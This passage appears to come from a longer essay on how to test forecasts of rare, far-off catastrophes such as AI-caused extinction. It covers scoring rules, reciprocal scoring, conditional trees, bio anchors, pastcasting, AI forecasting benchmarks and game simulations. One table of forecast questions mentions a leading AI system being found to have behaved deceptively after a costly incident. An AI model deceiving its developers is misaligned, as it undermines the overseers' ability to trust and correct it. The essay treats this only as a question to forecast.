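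Narayanan and Kapoor support this argument with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who face many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G never reports less than 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they estimate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G under the log score, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score.

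They reason that F's average advantage over G is tiny, because their forecasts differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%, and only slightly even there. The advantage is on the order of 0.01² with the log score and 0.01³ with the Brier score. But scores vary from one event to the next with a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N events has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). For this to be much smaller than F's advantage, N must be roughly 1/0.01⁴ with the log score and 1/0.01⁶ with the Brier score.

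These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. Nearly all the random variation comes from which questions each happens to get, since F might face many questions that are close to coin tosses while G gets easy ones. Tournament organisers usually avoid this by comparing people on the same questions. F and G would then give identical forecasts 99% of the time, and their scores on those questions would be the same.

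Narayanan and Kapoor didn't calculate this case, so the following working is not theirs. Take an event with a true probability p below 1%. If it doesn't happen, F's log score is better than G's by about 0.01 − p. If it does happen, F's score is worse by ln(0.01/p), because F had given it the lower probability. With p spread evenly between 0 and 1%, F gains 0.005 per question on average from events that don't happen and loses 0.0025 from the few that do. The net advantage is 0.0025, and the standard deviation of the difference on one question is about 0.0503. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after n such questions,

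0.0025 = 1.645 × 0.0503/√n, which gives n ≈ 1,100.

If the tournament instead covers the whole range of probabilities, only one question in 100 will help, so F needs about 110,000. The same steps for the Brier score give an average advantage of 0.000033, a standard deviation of 0.00058, and slightly smaller totals:

| What F and G forecast | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, all probabilities (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
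| The same events, all probabilities | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The last row is approximate, because only about five of the 1,100 events would happen and the method works better when more do. But the number of events needed is closer to a thousand than to a hundred million.

G is also a much better forecaster than the one Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. The events that G wrongly puts at 1% have an average true probability of 0.5%, so G overestimates them by only a factor of two on average. Hardly any of them are one-in-a-million events. Detecting G's error takes many questions because the error is so small.

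Now suppose a forecaster gives 1% to events whose true chance really is one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that 300 independent events of this kind would all fail to happen is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and another gives each a one in a million chance. The probability that none of the events occurs is about 5% if the first forecaster is right and 99.97% if the second is, so if none occurs, the evidence favours the second by about 20 to 1. Under the log score, the first forecaster loses about 0.01 on each question, or 3.0 in total, while the second loses 0.0003 in total. Large overestimates are therefore easier to detect than small ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call systematic overestimates of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable".

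But much of their objection still holds. Nobody seems to have hundreds of independent tail questions comparable to extinction caused by AI. Questions about plane crashes or earthquakes would test whether someone handles small probabilities sensibly, but not whether they understand AI. Questions about AI accidents would be closer to the subject, but they would also be correlated, and even a slight correlation greatly reduces the information they provide. If each event has a 1% chance, a correlation of 0.01 means that when one happens, the chance of any other rises to about 2%. By the formula for effective sample size used earlier, 300 such questions provide only as much information as about 75 independent ones, and no number of them would provide more than 100 independent ones do.

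Existing forecasting records don't provide the missing evidence, because IARPA's tournament included hardly any tail events. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their ways of selecting and training forecasters produce teams that can cope with tail risks. They expect the benefit of these methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but nobody knows how quickly.

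Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push estimates up. They argue that a person who is unsure should report the high end of their range, because the log score punishes a wrong 0% without limit. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, 0.1% or 10% would get the best expected score by reporting the average of these, about 3.4%, rather than 10%.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the average is the best number to report, but suggest that the middle value, 0.1%, may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. The average is the right number for deciding how much to spend on prevention. But nearly all of the 3.4% comes from the 10% possibility, so a forecaster who took that possibility a little less seriously would give a much lower answer.

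### If the world survives until 2100

For extinction, the problem of the long wait is mostly the tail problem again. Survival would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by a ratio of only 1.03, so someone who now thinks the two numbers equally likely to be right would end up 50.7% sure of the lower one. The result would be just as uninformative if the question closed next week, because both groups expect survival and differ only in how strongly.

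Favouring the lower forecasts by 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent questions like this one, none of them ending in disaster. A single disaster among the 112 would reduce the ratio to about 2.4 to 1. Questions about extinction itself could never provide this comparison, because there is only one future to observe.

One way around the long wait for outcomes is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked in some settings, but they don't think it helps with a lack of similar events or with tail risks.

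### The probability of a disaster and its size

Even if researchers could measure skill on tail events, the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb doubts that it would be much use. In a reply to Tetlock, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, argue that the probability of passing some threshold reveals little about how bad things will be beyond it. If K is the threshold and P(x) is the probability of a loss greater than x, the expected loss from events above the threshold is

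K × P(K) + the sum of P(x) over all values of x above K.

A yes-or-no forecast provides only the first term. Suppose two experts agree on a 10% chance that a pandemic will kill more than a million people, which makes that term 100,000 deaths. One expert thinks that doubling the death toll makes it eight times less likely, so the second term adds 50,000. The other thinks that doubling the toll only roughly halves the chance (a power of 1.1 instead of 3), so the second term adds a million. Both experts would get the same Brier score, though one expects about seven times as many deaths as the other.

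Taleb and colleagues estimate that the power is well below 1 for pandemics and wars, which makes the formula's expected loss infinite. Real losses can't exceed the number of people alive, but the expected loss would still depend mostly on the worst cases.

This is a serious objection to relying on the XPT's question about catastrophe, since "more than 10% of humanity" covers everything from the deaths of 800 million people to the deaths of almost everyone. The objection matters much less for extinction, where the number of deaths is nearly fixed and most of the uncertainty is about whether it will happen.

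Tetlock and colleagues had already replied that they never designed their programme to measure extreme risks. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and such answers could still provide early warning. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether raising the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would ever change a real decision. Each side has picked the example that suits it. A tenfold change in a small probability would often matter, but the tournaments have tested that kind of change least.

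### Who has to justify a number

If nobody can measure skill at forecasting extinction, that should undermine low estimates as much as high ones. A reader made this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how, given such unreliable forecasts, they could be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of evidence is not equal. Governments restrict people's freedom when they limit AI development, for example by banning the open release of models, and the people who lose by it are entitled to reasons they couldn't reasonably reject. High estimates of risk are being used to justify such policies, so those estimates need defending. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as who chooses to join the field. They write that low estimates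 would need the same scrutiny if people ever used them to argue for restrictions.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since developed this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they argue that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the risk, so restrictions might even do harm. They would prefer measures that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that the burden of proof should vary with the policy. A policy needs stronger justification if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out precaution, and they think voluntary testing of models before release needs relatively little justification.

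This is a reasonable principle for a government, but it doesn't make a low estimate any more accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor still make estimates of their own. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. They also write that if anyone uses the XPT's numbers, the superforecasters' deserve more weight than the AI experts', because forecasters have beaten domain experts in past research. But by their own argument, a record on other subjects shouldn't count here, and the evidence that superforecasters beat experts is weaker than they suggest.

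Their policies also depend on estimates. They cautiously recommend, among other measures, making powerful AI widely available, including through open models. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who supports wide availability anyway must think that such an AI is fairly unlikely, or that the benefits are worth the danger.

Taleb, like Narayanan and Kapoor, distrusts forecasts of rare disasters, but he concludes that society should guard against systemic risks, while they conclude that it should be slow to restrict AI. Tetlock and colleagues make the same point against people who want more precaution, arguing that without some judgement of probability, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

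Some invented numbers show how a decision can contain a hidden probability. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. It is worth its cost if the probability of disaster is above

$10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%.

A government that rejects the restriction is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, unless it doubts that the restriction would work or objects to it on principle. Both XPT groups' median forecasts are above that threshold, so the government would reach the same decision whichever group it believed. If the restriction cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and the two groups' forecasts would lead to opposite decisions.

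The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that the burden of proof should fall on people who dismiss the risk from AI. He argues that they must either be confident that the risk is negligible or be willing to ignore one that isn't, and he finds both unreasonable. He thinks even a 1% chance, within ten years, of developing a technology that humanity might not survive would call for urgent research and precautions.

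With a low bar like this, a person doesn't need a precise forecast and only has to decide whether 1% is too high. But Chappell's argument leaves open which precautions to take, and the disagreement is about that, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the idea that governments can treat "speculative" risks as a separate category.

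Ajeya Cotra, who is very worried about AI, has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share her concern. In Planned Obsolescence, she compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are probably true. Such rules are slow but protect people from bad policy, and she thinks relaxing them would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to sensible AI laws. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra estimates that scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus. She fears there will be far less time to reach one on AI. She would keep the high standard of evidence but try to meet it sooner by running many more experiments on how AI systems behave.

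## Ways of testing forecasts whose outcome is far off

Cotra's wish for earlier evidence applies to forecasters as well as AI systems. Researchers have looked for things they can score long before 2100, such as how well someone predicts other forecasters' answers, how the first steps towards an outcome turn out, or how well the same method would have performed in the past.

### Predicting other forecasters

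Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records, split them into two teams that can't communicate, and ask both teams the same question. Each person's penalty is the square of the distance, in percentage points, between their answer and the other team's median, and a larger penalty means a smaller prize. If that median is 4%, someone who says 6% has a penalty of 4 and someone who says 10% has a penalty of 36. The organisers can pay the prizes as soon as the question closes, even if nobody ever learns the outcome.

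People could also win by agreeing on an answer that took little effort. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate pandemic deaths over the next century, and win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and expect that work to lead everyone to the same number, their best plan is to do it too. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning an answer people settle on when they can't confer.

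Karger, Monrad and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the oil price and new Covid-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. In one group the prizes went to the most accurate forecasts, in another to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and in the control group to people drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters also competed on accuracy.

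The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | Error of best guesses | Error across the whole stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people who tried to match reality, though slightly worse on the second measure. Both groups beat the control group. But the first group didn't predict the superforecasters' answers very well. Their median answer for new cases in India was about 122,000, compared with about 117,000 in the control group and 75,000 among the superforecasters. The prize probably made people try harder, since they spent 44 minutes on the survey and the control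 group spent 37, but it couldn't give them the knowledge that better forecasters had.

The second study asked about outcomes that nobody could ever observe. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year and the next, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Without the word "immediately", a forecaster asked about deaths under a mask mandate might have reasoned that a mandate would come only if the epidemic got worse. She could then have forecast more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she believed that masks save lives.

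The two teams' policy rankings for 2020 were similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecast was that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save more than 40,000 lives that year, and that a $20 billion vaccine prize would save the fewest. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the weak effect of contact tracing. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had considered the best single policy.

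The agreement between teams is not very strong evidence that they were right. Both had read the same epidemiological models and news, and no comparison team worked without reciprocal scoring, so they might have agreed anyway. The forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked against the outcome, were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, but nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 had died by the end of September.

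### When everyone makes the same mistake

In the model that Karger, Monrad and colleagues use to justify their method, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best report is

(α × her own estimate + π × the answer she expects from others) / (α + π).

If everyone's information is independent and right on average, the forecaster expects the others to say roughly what she believes, so the formula gives her honest estimate. Suppose instead that everyone has read a famous report that puts some risk at 1%, and she has found good reasons for 5% that she thinks the others have missed. If the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth, her best answer is (5 + 4 × 1)/5 = 1.8%, and if she cared only about the prize, it would be 1%.

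Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams, so that if one forecaster finds a piece of information, someone on the other team probably will too. If each of 50 people on that other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This should help with an obscure article in a foreign language, but it won't correct a mistaken assumption that all 50 share. After the Covid-19 tournament, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes had not.

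For AI risk, the forecasts people give also depend on which panel they have to predict. A prize for matching the XPT's superforecasters would draw forecasts of extinction towards 0.38%, and one for matching its AI experts would draw them towards 3%. The method assumes that the organisers already know which panel should be the target.

The XPT's organisers called skill at predicting other participants' views "intersubjective accuracy". According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with more of it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This seems to favour the superforecasters' position, because someone who understands both sides and still gives a low estimate may have good reasons for it. There is also some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' views are good at forecasting near-term events. In the XPT, however, short-range accuracy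 had no clear relation to estimates of risk by 2100.

The finding could arise even if nobody had any insight into the risk. Suppose the median forecast of some danger is 1% and every participant simply assumes that other people agree with them. Someone who believes 1% predicts the median perfectly, someone who believes 0.1% misses by 0.9 percentage points, and someone who believes 10% misses by 9. The last two differ from the median by the same factor of ten, but the squared penalty is 100 times as large for the person with the high estimate. If the organisers scored distance on anything like this scale, low estimates and good predictions of others would go together automatically.

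Some participants do seem to have assumed that others agreed with them, since those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. If the tournament had been full of people like the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, whose median was 20%, the same habit would have made the sceptics look bad at predicting others' forecasts. A low estimate for every danger is also not much stronger evidence than a low estimate for one, because people who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons.

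An older method, the Bayesian truth serum, is designed to avoid rewarding people for repeating the majority's view. The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed it in 2004. Each person gives their own answer and predicts the share of others who will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel say that a risk is above 1%, but the panel predicted, on average, that 20% would say so. That answer earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. The majority answer earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, because it was less common than predicted. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

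A worried minority can therefore give its own view without losing the prize, which is the method's main advantage over reciprocal scoring. The proof that the method rewards honesty assumes, among other things, that people start from the same prior beliefs, which superforecasters and AI experts probably don't. Karger, Monrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made online survey answers more honest. But honest people can still be wrong, and dishonesty has never been the main suspicion about either group.

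### Chains of nearer events

Another approach is to find and score forecasts of events that would happen on the way to a catastrophe. The adversarial collaboration did this by looking for cruxes, and the Forecasting Research Institute also tried collecting them in interviews. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewer asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for a fairly plausible event by about 2030 that would change that probability a lot, then for a later event that would change it again. The events form the forks of a tree, and each path through it ends in a new probability of extinction.

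The staff turned the interviews into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the staff chose 13 for a slower survey. Questions drawn from the interviews and due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. So the public mostly forecasts AI events that these superforecasters think have little to do with extinction.

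Seven of the superforecasters also filled in a full tree, giving probabilities for all 16 combinations of four events. One branch requires two of these events to happen. The first is that by 2030, a panel of experts concludes that someone could soon make, at fairly low cost, a pathogen capable of causing extinction. The second is that by 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and experts judge that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the danger.

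The superforecasters started at 0.94% for extinction by 2100. They gave a 2.82% chance that both events would happen, and said that their estimate would then rise to 6.21%. If x is their average estimate in all other cases, consistency requires

0.0282 × 6.21% + 0.9718x = 0.94%, which gives x ≈ 0.79%.

This branch therefore contains nearly a fifth of all the risk they saw, although they thought it very unlikely. Their estimate would fall by about half if neither event happened, and rise almost elevenfold if all four events in the full tree did.

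The numbers depend heavily on a few people. The superforecasters' average had been about 0.26% the year before, and it rose mainly because one of them went from 1% to 4.2%. If the other six had all said zero, that answer would still have produced an average of 0.6%.

The ratings of individual questions are just as fragile. The superforecasters' top-rated question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop many people from accessing their money, voting, or moving about freely. Nearly nine-tenths of its average score came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Cases in which the event happened made up half of that person's original 0.1%.

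Trees do produce near-term forecasts on which the two sides differ. These are the average probabilities for four of the events due by 2030, with the strength of evidence each outcome would provide:

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps many people from money, voting or free movement | 16% | 37% | 2.3 to 1 for experts | 1.3 to 1 for superforecasters |
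| Developers or experts find that a leading AI system behaved deceptively, after a costly incident | 32% | 66% | 2.1 to 1 for experts | 2.0 to 1 for superforecasters |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 33% | 17% | 1.9 to 1 for superforecasters | 1.2 to 1 for experts |
| Extinction-level pathogens judged feasible soon | 39% | 25% | 1.6 to 1 for superforecasters | 1.2 to 1 for experts |

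Any one of these would provide more evidence than humanity surviving until 2100. If the four outcomes were independent and all favored the experts, the experts would be ahead by about 7 to 1; if all four favored the superforecasters, the superforecasters would be ahead by about 8 to 1. Only seven or eight superforecasters and five experts answered each question, so the result would apply more to these people than to superforecasters and experts in general.

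The events also test only the first part of each path, and the step from deceptive systems to extinction remains as hard to check as before. McCaslin and colleagues suggest looking again when the questions start to resolve in 2030, to see whether people change their estimates as they said they would. That would show whether the forecasters were consistent, but a consistent forecaster could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the probability of the last step.

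The institute might also have missed better questions. It screened out most of the 75 using quick guesses, with people who knew the concerned experts well guessing on their behalf. When real experts later rated the final set, a question chosen at random from the bottom half ranked second among those for 2030. Metaculus now hosts a public series based on the project, in which anyone can forecast the probability of extinction by 2100, four of the indicators, and how each would affect that probability.

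### Checking the parts of a model

A forecast based on an explicit model gives critics more to check, because some of the model's inputs may become measurable long before the outcome is known. A well-known example is Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated when people would be able to build AI capable of transforming the world.

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology, including the computing power of a human brain and all the calculation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She then estimated how quickly the available computation would grow as companies spent more, chips became cheaper and algorithms became more efficient. By her estimates, the available computation would reach the required amount in the early 2050s.

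*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a check John Crox made in 2025. He compared the forecasts of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who had updated her model in 2023, with data from Epoch AI. Both were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the huge investment in data centres. They ignored the growing length of training runs. Their worst miss was on algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%.

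Together, these errors meant that the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The effect on the date is easy to see in a simplified version of the model. Suppose AI in 2020 needed 12 more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of this adjusted computation, which is roughly the scale the post has in mind. The time required is

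12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years.

The first rate gives a date of about 2042 and the second about 2032. When Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved similarly, from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had acknowledged this weakness. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and she relied mostly on one study of image recognition. In that study, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, so algorithms improved by about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress, partly because researchers find it easier to improve at a narrow, well-defined test than at everything transformative AI would have to do. But image recognition was by then an easy problem on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, and progress at the frontier was faster.

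At least two people noticed weaknesses in Cotra's forecast before the results were in. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the forecast for algorithms had very little support. Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also thought she was overconfident because her model treated important inputs as single numbers instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many people now expect.

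Grading a forecast's inputs can help tell skill from speculation long before the headline date. Someone who guessed 2053 without a model would have left nothing to check in 2025 except the guess. In Cotra's case, readers could see from her inputs, 28 years before her median date, that she understood investment in AI unusually well and the pace of research much less well. They could then correct the faulty input and keep the rest.

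But the corrected date still depends on the biological comparisons, which nobody can test until somebody builds the system. The post leaves open whether averaging several odd estimates worked well or was lucky. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had objected that a wholly new approach to AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has appeared so far, though he was right that Cotra's date was too late. For extinction, forecasters don't even have comparable inputs that researchers could measure every year.

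### Rerunning a forecaster on the past

Researchers can test a language model on events that have already happened, provided they came after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. This is called pastcasting, and it lets researchers score the answers at once. People can't be tested this way on the 2016 US election, for example, because they remember who won. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that companies also give their AI forecasters snapshots of old data, change the instructions, and run the same questions again to see what improves the answers.

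The main danger is leakage, in which later information reaches the model. A search tool can return an old article that its publisher has since updated, or the training data can include a few recent documents. The choice of questions can leak information too, since someone writing questions in hindsight is more likely to ask about a war that broke out than about one that didn't.

Even a small leak can distort a system's score. Suppose a system would have a Brier score of 0.12 without leakage, but leakage gives it the answer to one question in ten. Its score improves to 0.108 with no added skill. This improvement is about a third of the difference between the scores of the public's median forecast and the superforecasters' on ForecastBench.

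Pastcasting also can't yet test forecasts over decades. A model whose training data end in 2025 has been trained on accounts of what happened before then. To test a 25-year forecast, researchers would need a model trained only on text from before about 2001. That model would have far less training data than today's models, so its forecasting record might be a poor guide to theirs.

### AI forecasters against people

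AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events.

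The test behind this claim measures how surprising the results would be if the AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so the results would not be surprising. They are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest advantage for either side. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to clients, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from July 2024 and that the superforecasters had answered only once, working largely alone, with little chance to update. The institute adjusts statistically for the AI systems having faced different, later questions, but admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecasts in the autumn of 2026. The point about teamwork is also sound, since teams did better than individuals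 in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

It also objects that the AI systems may partly be copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. *The copier line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than someone who repeated those prices, and that none demonstrably did better. If so, the benchmark can't show much about independent judgement on these questions, by machines or people.

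The Financial Times tried pastcasting on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, starting in November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system did as well as the market but no better, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. Before a cut in September 2025, for example, their forecast stayed at 100% while the AI's dipped below 90%. Good Judgment's forecasters know interest rates well, so the test favours them and is hard for a machine.

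Contests against current human forecasts avoid the problem of an old baseline. Hindustan Times reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, accepts that AI is now close to the best humans but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. People choose how much time to give them, and many of the best forecasters may not have entered.

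The fairest comparison of humans and bots is probably FutureEval, where Metaculus pays ten professional forecasters to answer the same questions as the bots at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Clear human lead? |
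|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The human lead had almost disappeared by the summer. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring gap, which rules out a gap as large as those of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, but Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin" is no longer accurate.

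These contests test AI over weeks or months, but the systems will also answer longer-range questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one a question about 2040 concerning a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections, and it gave a probability of 7%. Trusting that number, like trusting a human superforecaster's, means assuming that skill on short-range questions extends to questions years away. But a machine can answer thousands of questions quickly, so researchers will need much less time to separate its skill from luck on the questions that do resolve.

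AI could also fill in far larger trees than people. Ten yes-or-no events have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the superforecasters in the conditional-trees project found even 16 laborious. But Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition meant. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

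Causal questions are harder still, for the same reason that the Covid-19 study had to specify immediate policies. If a party tends to win elections when the economy is bad, a forecaster can correctly expect a bad economy after its victory without thinking that the victory will cause it. A system could try to separate causation from correlation by including the earlier state of the economy, and many other factors, in its tree. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

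Alexander says that AI forecasters, like the best human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress every year. This makes them less useful for settling the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. They are also trained on text that both groups wrote, and they score well by using methods much like the superforecasters', such as starting from base rates. If an AI system gave a 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100, its agreement with the superforecasters would add little independent evidence.

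### Worlds that can be replayed

Researchers can test forecasts in a computer game, which can provide thousands of futures, while the real world provides only one. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations develop technologies, trade and fight. A forecaster receives a report on the state of a game and answers questions about what will happen later. The program then plays on and scores the answers. The researchers can set any horizon, from the next few turns to a point far in the game's future, and learn the outcome soon afterwards.

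They can also load the same saved game many times and change only one thing. Suppose, as an invented example, that they replay a game 1,000 times with a treaty between two civilisations and 1,000 times without it, and war breaks out in 240 games with the treaty and 300 without. The treaty then lowers the chance of war by about 6 percentage points, roughly three times the difference that chance alone would typically produce. They can check forecasts of the treaty's effect against this result, which they could never do for forecasts of a real mask mandate's effect.

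Replays also make up for the shortage of tail events. If one forecaster gives a civilisation a 3% chance of being wiped out and another gives it 0.38%, the first expects about 30 disasters in 1,000 replays and the second about four. The result would almost certainly show which forecaster was closer.

So far the benchmark is meant to test AI systems, but superforecasters and domain experts could take the same tests. Their results could show, for instance, whether people who forecast well ten turns ahead also do well 200 turns ahead, and whether they can tell a 3% danger from a 0.38% one. Karger, Monrad and colleagues mention that superforecasters were well calibrated in earlier tournaments that included simulations of complex social systems, which is a small sign that some of their skill carries over to artificial worlds.

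Skill at forecasting Freeciv might not carry over to the real world. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast, but thinks the game may still show how much accuracy forecasters lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. That is plausible for elections and wars, which have rough equivalents in the game, but less plausible for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters disagree about what rules govern an AI catastrophe, whereas everything that can happen in Freeciv follows from rules its programmers wrote, and an experienced player has seen nearly every kind of disaster.
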